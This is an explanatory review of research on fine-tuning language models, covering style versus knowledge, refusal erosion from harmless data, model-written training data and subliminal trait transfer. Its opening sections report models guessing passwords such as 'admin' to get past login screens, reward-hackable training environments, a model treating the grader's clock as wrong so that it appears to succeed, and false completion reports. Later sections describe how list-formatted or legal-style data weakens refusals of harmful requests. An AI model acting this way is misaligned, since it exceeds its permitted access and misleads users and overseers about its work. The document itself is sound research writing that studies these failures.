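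The same arithmetic applies to requests the model can't carry out. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a finished task and 0 for either a failed one or an honest "I don't have access to that file". If the grader mistakes one invented result in ten for a finished task, inventing a result scores 0.1 on average, which is more than the model gets for being honest. Training then pushes the model towards invention, even though the grader catches nine invented results in ten.

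Some graders have the weakness that Kang and colleagues found in question answering. The team trained reward models, which predict how good a reply is, to judge whether answers were correct. When all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were correct, the reward model learned to score unfamiliar answers as correct by default. A grader like that could give full marks to a made-up file summary because it couldn't check the summary. The team also found that scoring too high did more harm than scoring too low, and designed reward models that avoid overestimating unfamiliar material.

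Anthropic found a case of this kind in its own training. In a small share of its computer tasks, the model met a login screen but had no suitable password in its prompt. Some attempts guessed common passwords such as "admin", and these scored higher than attempts that stopped. Anthropic then tested its models on tasks without this flaw in training. Every production model it tested tried to guess a password in every run, and Mythos 5.1 took more extreme steps to get past the obstacle in about 20% of runs.

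An audit then found that around half of Anthropic's computer-use environments, the simulated settings in which it trains models, either rewarded cheating or made it possible. The company has removed the flawed environments from later training runs until it can improve them. It had missed many of the flaws because it had checked the environments with older models that couldn't find the exploits.

This is strong evidence that the training rewarded models for continuing tasks they should have stopped. It is weaker evidence about how much of the behaviour the reward caused, because Anthropic had no otherwise identical model trained without those tasks. A model could also have learned from the web that people try "admin" when they are locked out.

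The result also limits what we can conclude from the GitHub test. Opus 4.8 did better than earlier models when the issue it had to tag didn't exist, but a few months later all the production models failed when they needed a password they didn't have. In both cases the model should stop and tell the user, but a model that handles one correctly may still mishandle the other. Anthropic lists impossible tasks among the possible blind spots of its automated tests.

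An early version of Opus 4.8 gave more direct evidence of the motive. One of its training tasks was to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. Instead of asking about the date, the model reasoned that the grader's clock might be set earlier. Anthropic says such cases suggest the model was then prioritizing the appearance of success over actual success. Anthropic found no clear examples of this in the finished model.

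A model trained to imitate office chat should learn to make promises, such as "I'll send it tomorrow". A model rewarded for completed work should instead learn to claim the work is done, such as "I've verified this", because a promise is unlikely to be rewarded. The Slack reply and Claude's false verification fit this pattern, but two examples can't establish it. Counting promises and completion claims separately, before and after each stage of training, would be a better test.

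During training, Anthropic uses an automatic classifier to flag episodes in which a model's final report contradicts what the model did. On a shared set of environments, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. It flags only clear cases, so the real rates are probably higher. The decline shows that later training doesn't have to make false reports more common.

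### Teaching a model to decline

Anthropic says it trains Claude to avoid claiming abilities it lacks and to decline when it isn't confident of an answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes another approach, still at an early stage, of training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. This would help with cases like the false verification, where the user can't tell from the final reply that anything is wrong.

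Refusals in the training data need to match the model's limits. In the third row of Kang and colleagues' comparison, the model was trained on as many "I don't know" replies as in the second, but they weren't matched to the questions it couldn't answer correctly. It learned to say "I don't know" at about the same rate whether or not it could answer. Similarly, a model trained on many refusals to open files could learn to refuse even when it has a tool for opening them, if the data never shows it using that tool.

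Even well-placed caution can mean fewer correct answers. Opus 4.8 gave the fewest wrong answers of six models on all four of Anthropic's factual tests, mainly because it declined to answer more often. When Anthropic subtracted wrong answers from correct ones, Opus 4.8 scored about the same as Opus 4.7. Users may prefer Opus 4.7 if they want a best guess and Opus 4.8 if they will act on the answer without checking it.

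Models that carry out tasks can also be too cautious. The guide that warns of Fable 5.2 stopping early also gives developers advice for when it asks for approvals it doesn't need or holds back routine work. Training only against false acceptance could make this overcaution worse.

Training a model to recognise missing tools should be easier than training it to recognise missing knowledge. Kang and colleagues had to question the starting model repeatedly to find out what it knew, whereas a developer can see from the record which tools and files the model has. The developer could write each prompt to summarise a file twice, once with the file and a response that summarises it, and once without the file and a response that asks for it. Because the prompt is worded identically in both, the model can lower its loss only by learning to check whether the file is there.

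## Does fine-tuning change only style, or also knowledge and conduct?

Experiments since 2023 show that fine-tuning can change which facts a model gets right and which requests it refuses, as well as its style. A model trained on an office archive, for example, may write shorter sentences but also promise to do work tomorrow. The experiments still support part of an influential view that pretraining gives a model nearly all its knowledge and abilities, and that fine-tuning only teaches it a style in which to use them.

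### The case for style

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, call this view the superficial alignment hypothesis. Alignment here means the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They reasoned that if this training mostly teaches a format, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's open model, on 1,000 prompts and replies. For 300 new prompts, crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned model's replies with those of other systems from 2023.

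| Compared with | LIMA's reply equal or preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| DaVinci003 | 65% |

This is a strong result for so little data, and people also tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of LLaMA trained on 52,000 examples. But the percentages count ties as well as wins, so people preferred GPT-4's reply 57% of the time.

The team also chose its examples carefully. When selecting answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, it kept only well-rated ones of at least 1,200 characters and dropped any written in the first person. Most Slack messages are too short and use the first person, so they would be excluded. LIMA shows that 1,000 examples can teach a consistent style. Its training data probably contained very few promises, so it doesn't show what a model learns from text full of them.

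Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared Llama 2 7B Chat with the pretrained Llama 2 token by token. At each point in the chat model's answers, they gave the pretrained model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. That token was the pretrained model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the other tokens were words such as "Hello", "However" and "Remember". The two models mostly agreed on facts, such as the name of a dog breed.

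The method makes the models look more alike than they would to a user, because the pretrained model always continues from the chat model's words rather than its own. If the two had a 77.7% chance of agreeing at each position, independent of the others, they would choose the same ten tokens in a row only about 8% of the time ($0.777^{10} \approx 0.08$). In practice, they differ most at the start of a reply, and those early differences affect the rest of it.

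The tokens that changed also include "sorry" and "cannot". Lin and colleagues count these as part of an assistant's style, but a model that writes "I cannot" instead of "Sure" has declined the request. Much of the disagreement about the hypothesis is over whether to class such changes as style or conduct. Refusals take up few tokens, so counting changed tokens makes a change in conduct look small.

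Still, Lin and colleagues have a second piece of evidence that the models had these abilities before fine-tuning. They gave pretrained models a system prompt and three worked examples in a polite, well-organised style. On their own set of 1,000 test prompts, the best of these models matched or beat their fine-tuned versions.

Style can also hide a lack of ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned smaller open models on ChatGPT's replies. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The models had copied its manner closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the starting model also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained copy 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, in a second reply, 83% of the time. The share of replies with an authoritative tone rose from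 57% to 98%.

But accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Raters without expertise or much time could easily miss errors stated confidently.

Some of that fall may be due to style. The test gives credit only for an exact match, so a chatty answer can be marked wrong even if it contains the right name. When Gudibande and colleagues trained on about 6,000 short questions and answers like those in the test, the scores rose to 22% and 27%. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the models forgot facts. There is much stronger evidence that they learned ChatGPT's style without gaining its knowledge.

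### How much information fine-tuning adds

Supporters and critics of the hypothesis have often used "knowledge" and "ability" in different senses. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a quantity. The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. If the program can also use a model's weights $\theta$, the complexity is

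$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the score to reach and $P$ is the program. The program can contain anything that adapts the model, such as compressed training examples, a small set of added weights or a prompt. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the team built many programs and treated their lengths as upper limits on the shortest length.

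On this definition, the hypothesis says that pretraining turns many hard tasks into ones that need only a short program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested this on mathematics, translation and instruction following, and their results mostly support it. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph, was enough for strong performance. However, pretrained models often needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores. Models that had already been through fine-tuning and later training reached the same scores with programs several orders of magnitude shorter. So training after pretraining contributes a lot, even if it mostly makes existing abilities easier to reach.

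A short program can also change conduct a great deal. For example, the instruction "Agree to every request and promise the work for tomorrow." is 57 bytes long. Task complexity measures how much a developer has to add to a model, and it poorly predicts how much users will notice the change.

Researchers still disagree about whether fine-tuning changes only style. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the style-only view as dominant, while *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists a similar idea, that fine-tuning is a thin filter over a neutral model, as a misconception. The second paper points out that fine-tuning updates the same parameters that hold a model's knowledge and skills. This explains how fine-tuning could damage knowledge, but only testing a model before and after can show whether it does.

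### New facts can damage old ones

An office archive contains many facts that aren't in any model's pretraining data, such as the day Tom's finance department closes the books. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured what happens when a model learns such facts. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each of a large set of factual questions many times, changing the worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions.

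The copies learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. If training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. They did more harm with longer training. A copy trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% when training stopped early and 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions the starting model reliably answered correctly, the copy's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

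A simple formula fitted the results across all the mixtures:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. If half the examples are unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 40.6% once the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. The prediction drops to 36.4% once it has learned the unknown ones too.

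Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in newer open models. They trained models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other known facts. In the main example, a small Qwen 2.5 model, accuracy on these rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. This fall did not occur when the training data contained only known facts.

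One possible explanation for the forgetting is Kang and colleagues' idea of a blind guess, in which training on unfamiliar answers teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows. Kaplan and colleagues tested another explanation, that new facts overwrite similar old ones. They invented facts about places and gave the places either realistic names or random codes. If the model were only learning to guess, both should cause the same amount of forgetting. Realistic names caused forgetting that grew with the number of facts, while random codes caused almost none, even with a million facts.

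This suggests that models lose facts they once knew because fine-tuning overwrites them. It doesn't refute Kang and colleagues, who studied how models respond to questions whose answers they never knew. Fine-tuning on an office archive could cause both problems. Its clients and projects have realistic names, so learning about them could overwrite facts the model knows, and its replies rely on files the model can't see, which could worsen how the model responds when it doesn't know the answer.

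Kaplan and colleagues also separated learning a format from learning facts by training only some of the model's layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately.

| Layers trained | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

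The model with only its attention layers trained still learned to answer in the required format, which is good evidence that style and knowledge can change separately. Training only those layers probably wouldn't stop a model from learning to put off work, because a reply like "I'll send it tomorrow" contains no new fact about the world and may be as easy to learn as a format.

The facts in a dataset can also affect conduct. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took 3,468 conversations written by volunteers and removed the claims that the starting model, Qwen 3 4B, couldn't recall consistently. They instructed the software that rewrote the replies to keep each reply's structure and style. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people.

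| | Original replies | Replies limited to known claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims supported by evidence | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Number of supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Requests refused | 4 | 252 |

The second model was more accurate largely because it declined half the requests. On a broader set of 500 subjects, the share of supported claims rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, and refusals rose from 2 to 55. Most of the refusals were on subjects where the first model had made things up, so the caution was fairly well placed. But the second model may partly have been imitating its training data, because the rewriting software could replace a reply with a refusal when too little of the original remained.

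### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Becker and colleagues made a model refuse more often by changing the facts in its training data. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found that changing only the format of the data can make a model refuse less often. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on sets of 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and replies, and sent it 520 harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it had fully answered none of them.

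| 100 harmless training examples | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 13.0% |
| Lists | 39.4% |
| Mathematics | 56.3% |
| Chosen at random, with the replies rewritten as lists | 55.5% |

Comparing the first and last rows isolates the effect of format, because the requests and subjects were the same in both. Turning the replies into lists more than quadrupled the rate. The gap of 42.5 points is far larger than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 8.6 points for the random examples and 5.4 for the rewritten ones.

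He et al. suggest that a refusal depends heavily on the first few words of the reply, so a model that has learned to begin with "1." may be less likely to begin with an apology. This fits Lin et al.'s finding that chat models differ most from pretrained ones at the start of a reply. The suggestion does less to explain why mathematics examples did so much more damage than random ones, since few replies in either set began with an apology.

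The wording of requests also matters. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on 10,000 harmless examples whose requests all asked for the same style, such as a poem or a legal document. They then sent the models harmful requests that asked for that style. The table shows how fine-tuning changed the share of harmful requests that succeeded, in percentage points.

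| Style | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
| Poem | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| News story | +39.7 | +34.2 | +1.6 |
| Legal document | +70.5 | +56.7 | +43.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |
| Code | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |

The effect is large but uneven. Training on news stories barely affected Gemma, while training on legal documents badly weakened refusals in all three models. In a smaller experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained Llama on each style and tested it on all of them. Refusals weakened most when the training and test styles matched, and training on a mixture of styles did the least harm.

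Adding safety examples worked better when they matched the style of the training data than when their styles were mixed. With 50 examples of refusals in the matching style, all three models were at least slightly safer than before fine-tuning, in all six styles. For Llama trained on poems, mixed-style examples still left a rise of 16.6 points, compared with a fall of 1.5 points when the safety examples also asked for poems.

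These experiments show that training a model on a style of reply can also change which requests it agrees to. Whether it refuses a request can depend on features that have nothing to do with the harm. A dataset can therefore change what a model will agree to even if every example in it is harmless. This differs from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in other areas.

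Both experiments measured the loss of a habit the model had learned in earlier training. Removing a habit may take much less data than teaching a new one, so the results don't show how easily a model would learn rules of conduct from an office archive.

### Do norms transfer as easily as style?

Norms are probably harder to learn than style, because nearly every message shows its writer's style, but a norm shows only in the situations it covers. Suppose Tom's log has 1,000 messages, all in lower case, and 100 of them answer vague requests. In 97 of those he agrees without asking questions first, and in the other three he asks first because the request came from a client. A model trained on the log would have 1,000 examples of his style but only three of how he treats clients. It might well learn to write in lower case and agree to vague requests, but not to ask clients questions first.

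*LIMA* allows a rough comparison of style and conduct within one dataset. Zhou and colleagues edited for a consistent style throughout, but only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a request. The model gave safe replies to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. It picked up the style more reliably than the practice of refusing harmful requests. Without a test of the model before fine-tuning, though, we can't tell how much those 13 examples contributed.

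A fine-tuned model can learn a norm by imitation if the norm appears often enough in its training data. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT also copied its tendency to avoid toxic text, and did so more as the training data grew. A norm of agreeing to every request should be at least as easy to copy from an office log, where it may appear many times a day.

In early work on norms, Peng, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model, on collections of stories (*Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, 2020). They then trained it further with a penalty whenever a classifier labelled a sentence as describing unacceptable behaviour. For plot outlines and science fiction, they used a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic in which one boy always behaves badly and the other well. That classifier worked poorly on everyday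 stories, so the team trained a separate one for them on labels it had collected itself. According to human raters, the penalty cut the share of sentences describing unacceptable behaviour from 58% to 23% in everyday stories, from 73% to 53% in plot outlines and from 27% to 18% in science fiction.

But the model was learning what to write about, not how to treat a user. A model can write a story about a boy who keeps his word and still promise to send a file it doesn't have. The improvement also came from the penalty, so it doesn't show that imitating well-behaved text would have been enough.

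*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to conduct. The model controls a newcomer in a simulated place such as a café, where the other characters follow an unstated rule. The rules are arbitrary and cover things such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take, so the model can't rely on customs it learned in pretraining. It has 200 steps to watch the others and see who gets penalised. Then it must finish new tasks without ever breaking the rule.

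The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, did this in 55.3% of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, and in 90.7% when the team told it the rule, so most of its difficulty was in working out the rule rather than following it.

Li and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on 17 others of the same general kinds.

| Training task | Task finished without breaking the norm | Average task completion |
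|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choose a permitted action | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Judge another character's action | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Choose actions and judge others | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The best result, 13.7%, is modest and rests on few cases. It amounts to 7 successes out of 51 if the team ran three tests for each norm, as it did in the main experiment. A test counts as a success only if the model also finishes the whole task, and average task completion nearly doubled, so some of the gain may come from getting around the café better. The trained models still hardly ever revised their idea of the rule after watching other characters.

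This tested whether a model can learn to discover new norms, which is harder than absorbing one norm from thousands of examples. A model could copy a habit of agreeing first without representing it as a rule, but then it may not adjust to a workplace with other expectations. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that when people can write a norm down, it is simpler to state it in the prompt.

### What each result supports

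The answer to whether fine-tuning is superficial depends on which of three things a researcher measures.

| Evidence | Style | Knowledge | Norms and other conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 1,000 consistent examples can set it | No direct test | Mixed results from 13 partial or full refusals |
| Lin and colleagues | Accounts for most changed tokens | Mostly the same as before | Some changed tokens decide whether to refuse |
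| Gudibande and colleagues | Copied almost completely | No broad gain | Avoidance of toxic text copied too |
| Vergara-Browne and colleagues | No separate test | Strong task performance can need little added information | No test |
| Gekhman and colleagues; Kaplan and colleagues | Models learn an answer format quickly | Models learn new facts slowly and lose old ones | No test |
| Becker and colleagues | Rewriting aimed to preserve it | Fewer unsupported claims | More refusals |
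| He and colleagues; Xiao and colleagues | The feature they varied | Not the main subject | Fewer refusals of harmful requests |
| Peng and colleagues | No separate test | No test | A penalty changed the behaviour in stories |
| Li and colleagues | No test | No test | Weak transfer to new norms |

None of these experiments varied the number of promises in the training data, so we can't use the superficial alignment hypothesis to predict whether a model trained on Slack messages will make promises. A developer needs at least three tests to find out what such a dataset has changed. They can measure the change in style by comparing message length and wording, and check for any loss of knowledge by repeating questions that the starting model answered correctly. To find a change in conduct, they would have to send the model requests it should refuse or can't carry out, both in the informal style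 of the training data and in plain English.

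## Does it matter who or what wrote the data?

Two datasets with the same questions and equally correct answers can change a model differently because different writers worded the answers. Developers can get replies for fine-tuning from people, another model or the model they plan to fine-tune. The model's own replies tend to disturb it least, while replies from another model can lead it to adopt that model's name and habits. A model can even pass on a preference through seemingly unrelated text, such as lists of numbers.

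### Answers from people, from GPT-4 and from the model itself

In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) compared the three sources on reasoning tasks. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open chat model, on 1,000 questions at a time from datasets that included GSM8K (school mathematics), the algebra part of MATH (harder problems) and ECQA (common-sense questions). These three datasets already had worked answers written by people, and GPT-4 wrote a second set.

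The team produced Mistral's own answers in two ways. In one, Mistral reworded the human answers in its own style, and the team kept the reworded versions that still reached the right result. In the other, GPT-4 corrected Mistral's attempts with as few changes as possible. The table gives Mistral's accuracy on new questions from the dataset it trained on.

| Source of the training answers | GSM8K | MATH algebra | ECQA |
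|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 41.3% | 18.5% | 50.4% |
| People | 43.4% | 20.6% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 59.7% | 30.2% | 72.2% |
| People, reworded by Mistral | 51.0% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| Mistral, corrected by GPT-4 | 56.2% | 31.4% | 69.9% |

The human answers barely helped on GSM8K. The 19.6% in the algebra column comes from a model trained on only about 240 examples, because just 24% of the reworded algebra answers were correct. Human answers to the same questions gave 17.4%, so the low score doesn't show that rewording failed.

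Extra detail doesn't seem to explain the success of GPT-4's algebra answers, though they were twice as long as the human ones. When the team asked GPT-4 for even more detailed steps, accuracy fell from 30.2% to 23.9%. Mistral's corrected answers were shorter than GPT-4's on average and worked about as well.

Ren and colleagues think familiarity matters too, and they measure it by perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token), which is low for text that the model predicts well. For Mistral, the human answers had much higher perplexity than those from any of the models.

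To separate familiarity from content, the team had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers and sorted the versions by Mistral's perplexity. On algebra, training on the more familiar set (perplexity 2.10) led to 30.3% accuracy, compared with 23.1% for the less familiar one (4.66). The gap was 5 points on GSM8K and 2 on ECQA. This is fair evidence that wording matters, though a paraphrase can also muddle a reasoning step without changing the final answer.

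The writer made the biggest difference on tasks outside the training data. Mistral scored 41.3% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning. Training on human-written algebra answers cut this to 26.4%, while training on GPT-4's answers raised it to 55.3%. Llama 2 13B, however, scored about 35% after training on either set.

### Why familiar replies change a model less

At each position in a reply, training raises the raw score of the token in the data by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave it. The increase is nineteen times larger for a token with a probability of 0.05 than for one with a probability of 0.95. Most of the change therefore comes from tokens the model didn't expect.

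In the extreme case, the starting model writes every reply itself at a temperature of 1, nobody filters the replies, and training uses the same prompts. The average push on the weights is then

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

where $y$ runs over all possible replies and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Apart from chance, the model learns nothing from its own unedited text. It can learn only from a difference between how it wrote the replies and how it trains on them. Someone may have corrected the replies, thrown some away, or removed an instruction that the model had when it wrote them.

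Self-distillation makes use of this. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the starting model rewrite each reference answer in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten answers with the usual loss. This is meant to teach the task while staying close to the text the model would write anyway. The method depends on the model's ability to rewrite answers correctly, which Mistral struggled to do with algebra.

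Checking only the final answer doesn't fully solve that problem. Ren and colleagues also trained Mistral on its own attempts at ECQA, keeping only those that chose the right option. It scored 58.6%, compared with 68.0% when trained on human explanations, because many of the attempts had reached the right option by bad reasoning.

Answers from one model are more alike than answers from many people. *SCAR* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo consistently structured its answers with bullet points and used similar linking phrases. When asked about sorting algorithms, it reliably offered merge sort or quicksort, whereas human answers included even StoogeSort, a deliberately inefficient method. A model trained on many people's answers has to spread its probability over many ways of writing.

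A reply can be unsuitable for a model even when its wording is familiar. If the starting model reworded Tom's "will send tmrw morning" in its own style, the reply would have lower perplexity but would still contain a promise to send something the next morning.

### Another assistant's name

Models trained on another assistant's output sometimes give that assistant's name as their own and repeat its refusals and stock phrases. Ordinary imitation can explain this identity leakage. If some replies in the data begin "As a language model trained by OpenAI", the student learns to begin that way, regardless of who trained it. The models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's replies picked up its lists and confident tone in the same way.

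*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) tested 27 models with questions such as "Who are you?" and found that seven (25.93%) were confused about their identity. The researchers then compared the models' outputs on other prompts and concluded that the confused models' outputs differed enough to show they weren't copies of other models.

But this doesn't rule out some training on another assistant's replies. A few thousand ChatGPT conversations, or web pages that quote ChatGPT, could give a model the wrong name and leave most of its other output distinctive. The study shows how often models give the wrong name but not why. Finding the cause would require training two copies of a model on data that differs only in whether it includes the replies that name an assistant.

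A developer can at least search a dataset for names and standard refusals and delete them before training.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Searching training data for references to a trait can't catch subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write text on an unrelated subject. They then removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the rest, and the student still picked up the trait. This worked with number sequences, computer code and written reasoning, and also when the trait was misaligned behaviour.

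van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment with the original code:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
2. The teacher continues short number sequences 30,000 times.
3. A filter removes every reply that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the team keeps 10,000 of the rest.
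4. The team fine-tunes a student, which is a fresh copy of the same starting model, on those numbers without the animal prompt.
5. A control student trains on numbers that the model wrote with no animal prompt.
6. Both students answer neutral questions about their favourite animal.

The effect can be very large. In a test with politicians instead of animals, the control student based on Qwen2.5 7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student whose teacher was prompted to love Trump named him in about 78%.

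The effect is also erratic. It was smaller in Gemma 3 4B than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. Chess moves carried preferences less well than numbers did. One-digit sequences had a stronger effect than three-digit ones, although the team had expected shorter numbers to carry less information. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which covers 30 traits, also found that the strength of transfer varies widely among them.

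Naming an animal more often is weak evidence of a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most experiments use teachers that like something, so they can't show whether the student learned to like it too or only to bring it up. Qwen's animal students support this caution, since they gave a valid one-word answer only about half the time, compared with 99% for the control.

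### Why a shared starting model helps

The original paper explains the effect with a theorem about two models that start from the same weights. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix that shows how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, its weights move by

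$$\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta \lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it moves partly in the teacher's direction whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs. This holds whatever the text is about. If the two models started from different weights, each would have its own $J$, and the result could be positive or negative.

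*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that this guarantee covers only the student's first step, near the shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested what happens over a full training run, using small networks that read handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that meant nothing. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started with the same initial weights and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs, using only images of random noise.

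The student could then read digits with 55% accuracy on average, where guessing gives 10%. Its updates pointed towards better digit reading on 78% of steps, though the average alignment was tiny (a cosine similarity of 0.0075). When the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed in that direction, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the alignment causes the transfer, at least in a small network.

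In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked inside language models for the reason a student model picks up a teacher's trait from numbers the teacher wrote. A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. Giving the teacher a system prompt about loving cats has nearly the same effect as adding such a vector, and fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar one. When the team removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, students picked up almost none of the trait.

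*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) seems to contradict this. Hadley and Gultepe found that students resembled a steering vector only if their teachers had been steered with one, not if the teachers had been given a system prompt. Both results could be right, because Hadley and Gultepe compared all the students with a vector built from requests such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues built theirs from the teacher's actual prompt.

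Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, which made the effect 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. Noise should have weakened the effect if the numbers encoded meaningful associations, such as nines for a cat's nine lives. The link between the animal and the numbers therefore seems to depend largely on arbitrary details of the weights, which a copy of the model shares.

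### Is a shared starting model necessary?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and many readers concluded that teacher and student must share a starting model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models whose initial weights and pretraining data they could vary separately. They counted the runs in which a student favoured the target animal more than every control student did.

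| Pythia 160M teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the last row is well above chance, and preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo, two separate model families. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start, but a shared start makes it much stronger. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a sufficient condition for transfer, not a necessary one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

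Part of the signal is in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only these frequencies. Students still picked up 40–92% of the preference in Pythia, compared with 5–36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers seems to matter more in some models than in others.

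A second dispute is about the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation, especially its rank, which sets the size of the added matrices. Before training, Qwen named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers generated by a model that loved wolves, it did so 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights.

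The system prompt mattered as much. The rank-32 student was trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and without it the student named the wolf only 13% of the time. Anyone who tests a fine-tuned model with a different system prompt from the one used in training could miss the trait.

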